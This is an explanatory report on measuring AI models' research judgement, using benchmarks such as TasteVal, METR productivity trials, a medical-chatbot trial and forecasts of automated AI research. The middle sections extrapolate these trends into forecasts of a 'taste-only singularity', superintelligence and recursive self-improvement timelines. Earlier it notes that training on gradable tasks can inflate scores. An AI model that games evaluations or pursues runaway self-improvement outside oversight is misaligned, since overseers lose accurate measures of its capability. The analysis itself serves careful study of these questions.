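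Even when the exact questions stay secret, developers can train models on similar ones. METR points out that any task a computer can grade can become a training exercise. To keep gradable tasks from overstating models' ability, test designers therefore have to make them more realistic than the exercises labs already use, which is difficult. Jaffe and Sherburn think labs may not yet be training directly for experimental taste. If labs start, scores could rise faster than performance on real research.

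Changes to a test can also create apparent growth. When METR introduced its larger set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation. But it had also replaced its testing software, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the same tasks under the old software.

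Anyone comparing scores from different dates has to check for such changes. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the software that models use to attempt the problems. If part of a test has to change, researchers can run several old and new models under both versions to measure how the change affects scores. TasteVal avoids the problem by using the same Coder for every model.

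Changing the judge can matter even more. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five language models graded the same systems on a conversation test. When each system had one judge and one answer per question, differences in the judges' strictness accounted for more than 94 per cent of the variance in the overall score. If a developer switched to a more generous judge between two releases, the later model would seem to have improved even if it hadn't. Anthropic doesn't say whether the same version of Claude judged every model in the next-step test.

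Better elicitation of newer models can have the same effect. On TasteVal, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at the maximum. At the recent rate of growth, that difference equals about three and a half months of progress. A researcher who tested old models at low effort and new ones at high effort would see rapid growth even if the models were equally good.

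Jaffe and Sherburn ran every reasoning model at its highest available setting except GPT-5.2, which they ran one level lower. The steep part of the trend begins with GPT-5.2, so if the lower setting reduced its score, later growth would look faster than it was. This probably explains little of the steepness, since GPT-5.4 scored even lower at its highest setting.

A benchmark eventually stops being useful as models approach its maximum score. Once they solve nearly every task, a much better model can score only slightly higher, and a few faulty tasks can decide the ranking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. TasteVal has plenty of room above the experts' scores, so this is not yet a problem for it.

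Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, can help show whether growth is real. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast over the two years to December 2025 as over the two years before. But that speed-up began in April 2024, long before TasteVal's trend changed, so the two findings don't confirm each other. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted their multipliers against the index instead of against time, the trend still became steeper at GPT-5.2, so a general speed-up in AI progress can't fully explain the faster growth in the multiplier. Either models have improved unusually fast at choosing experiments, or something about these eight tasks suits the newest models.

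### When a baseline gets too old

Human performance changes over time, as model performance does. An engineer who used to read error logs line by line may now ask an AI agent to summarise them, so her score from two years ago no longer describes how well she works. A fixed baseline eventually stops describing people accurately, even if it is still useful for measuring models.

METR's studies of experienced programmers show how quickly a measured gap can change. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. By late that year, the original programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less, though both of these later results could be due to chance.

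METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruitment harder. It thinks these problems probably made AI look less useful than it was.

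Anyone collecting a new baseline without AI will face similar difficulties. The people who agree to take part may be those who rely on AI least, and others may be out of practice at working without it. Giving everyone the same cases stops them from withholding tasks they dislike, and higher pay should bring in more people who would otherwise refuse. METR is considering both changes.

The old baseline is still worth keeping for measuring growth, because gaps measured against different baselines can't be compared directly. Suppose the engineers in the invented test scored 60 last year and similar engineers score 72 today with better tools. The models' rise from 48 to 66 is still 18 points, but the latest model, which leads last year's engineers by six points, trails today's by six. The researchers in Anthropic's next-step test worked with the Claude models of early 2026, so their choices can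 still help to rank new models but are a poor guide to how a new model would compare with researchers who use today's tools.

A new human baseline is necessary when people in the target group adopt a tool that changes how they make the decision, or when the test's designers change the cases or the marking. An employer also needs one before using an old score gap to decide whether to replace current staff. If the people who set the new baseline also judge some of the original cases, their scores can be compared directly with the original group's.

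A small retest can show whether a full one is worthwhile, but only if the change is large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the original baseline came from thirty engineers, the average score of ten new engineers would have to differ from it by about seven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The retest would probably detect a rise from 60 to 72 but could easily miss a rise to 63, which would be enough to halve the model's lead.

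## From a score gap to a claim about capability

Suppose a retest confirms that the model in the invented example beats today's engineers at choosing which check to run, by 66 to 60. That result still covers only one test, while an employer wants to know who would decide better in next week's investigation, and a forecaster wants to know how much AI research could speed up if decisions improved.

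Whether a score supports a claim about capability depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it reflects the ability that the test's designers say it measures. A precise score can have low construct validity. Bathroom scales give almost the same reading every time, but they would be a poor test of fitness.

### The premises behind the claim

Anyone who concludes from the six-point lead that the model has better judgement than the engineers relies on four premises:

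1. The scores reflect how good the decisions were.
2. The gap comes from judgement, and not from wider knowledge, speed or the answer format.
3. The decisions in the test represent those that people make at work.
4. The advantage survives in real settings.

The conclusion depends on all four assumptions. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41 per cent.

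Scores may fail to reflect the quality of decisions because every reference standard also rewards something else. Expert labels reward agreement with particular experts, and outcomes reward luck. But these standards have different flaws, so a lead that appears under several of them is probably real. Models don't yet have such a lead in research taste. The leading models beat the best experts on TasteVal, which uses outcomes, but trail researchers on TASTE, which uses expert labels. The two benchmarks also test different decisions, so it is unclear whether the standard or the type of decision explains the difference.

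Even if the scores are sound, the model may score higher because its training data covered more than the engineers have read. Suppose 40 of the 100 crashes have causes that somebody has described online. The model chooses well in 36 of those 40 crashes and in 30 of the other 60, while the engineers choose well 60 per cent of the time in both groups. The model then leads by six points overall but trails by ten points on the 60 crashes whose causes nobody has described online.

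Knowing what others have tried is arguably part of good judgement, and an employer whose crashes are mostly familiar would value it. Separating that knowledge from the rest of judgement matters more to someone predicting how the model will do on new problems. Researchers can test whether knowledge explains a model's lead by giving people more of what they lack. Giving doctors references cut MAI-DxO's lead over them from 61 points to 47, so most of that lead had some other cause. TasteVal's experts also read up on their field first, but knowledge could still explain part of the models' lead there, because the models' best solutions mostly combined published methods. The models' speed could also have helped, since thinking and reading between experiments used none of the chip time.

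Tests also tend to present decisions more neatly than work does. On TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem, and a program reports progress after each attempt. Hiding the scoring rule roughly halved two models' compute multipliers. Jaffe and Sherburn reply that both models lost a similar share, so they found no evidence that the multiplier grows more slowly on messier tasks. But their evidence comes from only four tasks and concerns only the growth rate. The models' lead over people could still be smaller or larger on messy work.

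In real settings, someone often has to give the model the facts and then decide whether to follow its advice, and either step can go wrong. An agent that reads the logs and runs the checks itself avoids both problems. But many people use models as advisers, and two groups of researchers have tested how much those people gain.

### When the public asked chatbots for medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine having a medical problem at home. The ten written scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a service on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right service, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

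The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model alone: chose the right service | Chatbot mentioned a relevant condition to the user |
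|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone. The users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group did about as well at choosing a service but better at naming conditions, where its odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named a relevant condition a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47 per cent of the time.

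Much of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. More was lost afterwards, because users often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. In the users' final answers, 38.7 per cent of the conditions were correct, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

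On the next-step decision of which service to use, the models alone were right 56 per cent of the time, while participants across the four groups were right 43 per cent of the time. Having a model to consult did not improve people's choices. Bean and colleagues also found that two common substitutes for a human trial would have missed this problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. When a language model played the patient, it chose the right service 57 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, but its results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

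The trial doesn't show that the models had poor judgement, because they often lacked the facts they needed. But a good doctor notices which facts are missing and asks for them. Microsoft's test of step-by-step diagnosis does include asking questions, but the Gatekeeper answers them from a complete case file, which real patients don't have. Bean and colleagues also used models from 2024 and participants who only imagined being ill. Newer models would probably do better alone, but the researchers consider it unclear whether people using them would too.

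### Believed speed and measured speed

The same difficulty arises with skilled users. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's first trial of AI tools with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. They estimated the effect as:

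change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39. For a task that would take an hour without AI, they thought they were taking 48 minutes when they were taking 71. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 per cent saving and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

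To find out why, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, examined 21 possible causes, and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting, where people knew large, mature projects very well and had to meet high standards. They warn that the result does not imply AI is useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail in the same setting.

The trial mostly measured execution, since the programmers had already chosen what to work on, but it also gives evidence of how well they judged when to use AI. AI was optional in the AI-allowed condition, so programmers who always knew when it would help should have been no slower on average. Unless chance or the trial's procedures explain the slowdown, they used AI on tasks they would have finished faster without it, and they failed to notice this after weeks of practice.

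METR's follow-up, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, suggested a time saving that could be due to chance. METR found that many programmers were reluctant to work without AI, and that its measure of time was becoming less reliable. Some people ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task took. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which task times alone don't show. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

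Neither trial compares a person's choices with a model's in the same job, so neither can confirm or refute a lead like Opus 5.5's on TasteVal. They do show that the last premise needs its own evidence, because people with access to a capable model can fail to benefit from it, and can believe it is helping when it is making them do worse.

### From a doubling rate to a forecast

Forecasters have to infer even more from a score gap, because they need to know what better judgement would do to AI research as a whole. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to estimate this effect by putting TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how automating AI research would change its pace. In some runs, better research taste alone leads to a "taste-only singularity", in which research keeps accelerating, with each doubling arriving sooner than the one before.

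One of the simulation's inputs is how fast taste improves as general capability rises on Epoch AI's index. Since GPT-5.2, TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on that index, whereas the simulation had used a doubling about every 8 points. With the faster rate, the share of runs with a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

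These results depend on several assumptions:

- Taste improves as fast, per index point, in frontier research as it does on TasteVal's eight tasks.
- The rate since December 2025 continues for the whole period of the forecast.
- The parts of research taste that TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the parts it does.
- The simulation's other settings are right. Jaffe and Sherburn took them from the August 2026 estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers.

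Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". Their tasks are small and quickly scored. Nobody has measured whether the rate is the same in the large parallel experiments that leading laboratories run, where it could be lower or higher.

The growth rate is also uncertain on TasteVal itself. The best estimate is 4.6 points per doubling, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8. The data therefore don't rule out the slower rate of about 8 that produced the 51 per cent in the simulation.

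The assumption about untested skills matters at least as much. Suppose overall taste grows at the average of two rates, one for designing experiments and one for choosing problems. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points and problem choice every 15.7 (TasteVal's rate before GPT-5.2), overall taste doubles every 7.1. That removes most of the difference from the original setting. The equal weights are invented, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe their forecasts as upper bounds if the other parts of taste improve more slowly.

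In a forum post in *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) applies a similar idea to a model derived from the AI Futures Project's work, separating two kinds of taste. One is picking small experiments whose results will hold at a larger scale, which people can check by running the larger experiment. The other is knowing whether a measured improvement has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the AI Futures Project's rate, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in June 2027. If the skill that is hard to check improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. Both rates are assumptions, so the post doesn't establish which date is likelier, but it shows that the assumption about an untested skill can move the forecast by 20 months.

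Jaffe and Sherburn also tried an economic model by Tom Cunningham and others, which asks when improvements in AI software would sustain themselves. In that model, each point on the index has to raise research effort by 0.154 in logarithmic terms, or about 17 per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors estimated the actual effect at about 0.09, without counting research taste. On TasteVal's trend, taste makes the computing used for experiments more productive by:

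ln 2 ÷ 4.6 = 0.151 per index point

This benefit applies only to the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. If AI directed every experiment and nothing was spent on human researchers, progress would sustain itself under most of the values that Cunningham's group considers plausible for the return to better researchers. If human researchers still received a third of research spending, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. The result therefore depends heavily on full automation, and a benchmark of experimental taste can't show how close laboratories are to full automation.

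In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They don't name TasteVal among the sources in their list of methods. One of the methods is called "research taste linear extrapolation", but it extrapolates the recent overall pace of AI progress. The biggest influence on the update was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

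That influence was large. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Their favourite method extrapolated how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, by estimating how quickly the gain over unaided work doubles. For example, a speedup of 1.5 times would become 2 times after one doubling and 3 times after another. Less than three months later, they took METR's study to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given a speedup that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November.

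The two forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because both rely on versions of the same simulation. Their evidence differs, though. Jaffe and Sherburn measured decisions on a test and assumed an effect on research, while METR tried to measure the pace of research and then estimate how much of it was due to AI.

### What the laboratories' own data show

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed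 that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

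Outsiders can check only part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers still have to take much of the argument on trust, though this is better than having only the company's own account.

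The study also provides little evidence about judgement in particular. The index would rise if Anthropic's models improved faster because AI wrote code more quickly, because AI chose better experiments, or because people used the time they saved to choose better experiments themselves. Since the index covers well-specified tasks, it also shares a limitation with TasteVal. Faster progress on problems with clear answers could hide slower progress on deciding what to build.

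A doubled pace is compatible with TasteVal's results, where the compute multiplier rose about eightfold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 in less than a year, because a model's taste affects a laboratory's progress only when the model chooses the experiments. While people were still better at choosing them, a rise in the multiplier from 0.28 to 0.8 gave a laboratory little reason to let the model choose.

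OpenAI's figures suggest that people still make the most important judgements. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.

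OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the stages of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. That share doesn't measure influence, because a decision to drop a project might take one sentence, while the project's code might run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have supplied the judgement that a next-step test is meant to measure.

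The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing capacity also grew, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the experiments, and a researcher who is very good at choosing them might run fewer.

Researchers see how their own work has changed, so surveying them is a quick way to estimate how much AI helps, but the estimate may be too high. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. Programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their working time to 0.80 of the usual figure when it had raised it to 1.19, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made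 an error of that size, their real output was about 2.7 times what it would have been without AI. There is no strong reason to expect the same error with much better tools, but self-reported gains clearly should be adjusted downward to some degree.

METR has become cautious about such surveys. METR (2026) concluded that the survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR (2026) still runs surveys as "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. They are cheap, and some questions would be impossible to study without them.

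Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that no single measure can show how far AI research has been automated. Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, not how people generate ideas and choose among them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests with records of how researchers spend their time, the share of the budget spent on computing, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. They also suggest randomised comparisons of people and AI. To test research taste, a laboratory could take a few hundred planned experiments and randomly assign a person, a model or both together to choose each next step. That would test decisions on real work with real consequences, which none of the published laboratory figures do.

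### Choosing problems, and the value of cheap judgement

Anthropic calls its next-step result only "an early signal" that models are getting better at the judgement calls research depends on. That modest claim is reasonable, because the test can compare models with one another but can't show whether they are better than people. In the same article, Anthropic says people still have the advantage in research taste, including choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

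Anthropic suspects that people's advantage in research taste may be temporary. Models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, then got good at both, and the same might happen with research taste. But Anthropic also accepts that more data and computing may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. A rising score on next-step decisions doesn't show which view is right, because the researcher has already chosen the problem.

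The evidence on choosing problems is thinner and less favourable to models. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (November 2026), Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. Someone who tested only study design would have concluded that models had overtaken this researcher. However, a model that can't improve on this researcher's questions might still choose better ones than most academics would.

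TASTE and *IdeaTaste* support the same conclusion, though both measure agreement with people. The claim that nobody has tested how models choose problems is therefore too strong. The equal-budget comparison that *rTaste* suggests is still missing.

How much poor problem choice matters depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, models could speed up a great deal of research without ever choosing a direction well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as one of the central conclusions of METR's study that no bottlenecks were observed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that poor problem choice is already holding Anthropic back, since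 people there may still be choosing the problems.

A model can also be valuable when its judgement is merely adequate. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor performed worse than the strong model trained on correct answers, and the score was the percentage of that gap recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could try many more things than the researchers and use a clear score to see what had worked, so the comparison doesn't show that each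 of their choices was better than a researcher's.

Whether that approach pays depends on the cost of a wrong choice. Suppose an expert picks a useful experiment 60 per cent of the time and charges $900 for each choice, while a model does so 40 per cent of the time for $10. Dividing the total cost of each attempt by the chance of success gives the average cost of one useful result:

| Cost of running each experiment | Expert | Model |
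|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,667 | $275 |
| $1,770 | $4,450 | $4,450 |
| $10,000 | $18,167 | $25,025 |

The model's judgement is worse than the expert's whatever an experiment costs, but the model is six times cheaper when experiments cost $100 each. The expert's better choices are worth paying for once an experiment costs more than $1,770. Large training runs cost far more than that, so a laboratory might sensibly let models choose its small experiments and have people choose the large ones.

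The calculation assumes that checking whether an experiment was useful costs nothing. On TasteVal, a program does this in minutes, but a result in safety research might need careful expert review. If each review cost $2,000, the expert would be the cheaper choice even if the experiments were free.
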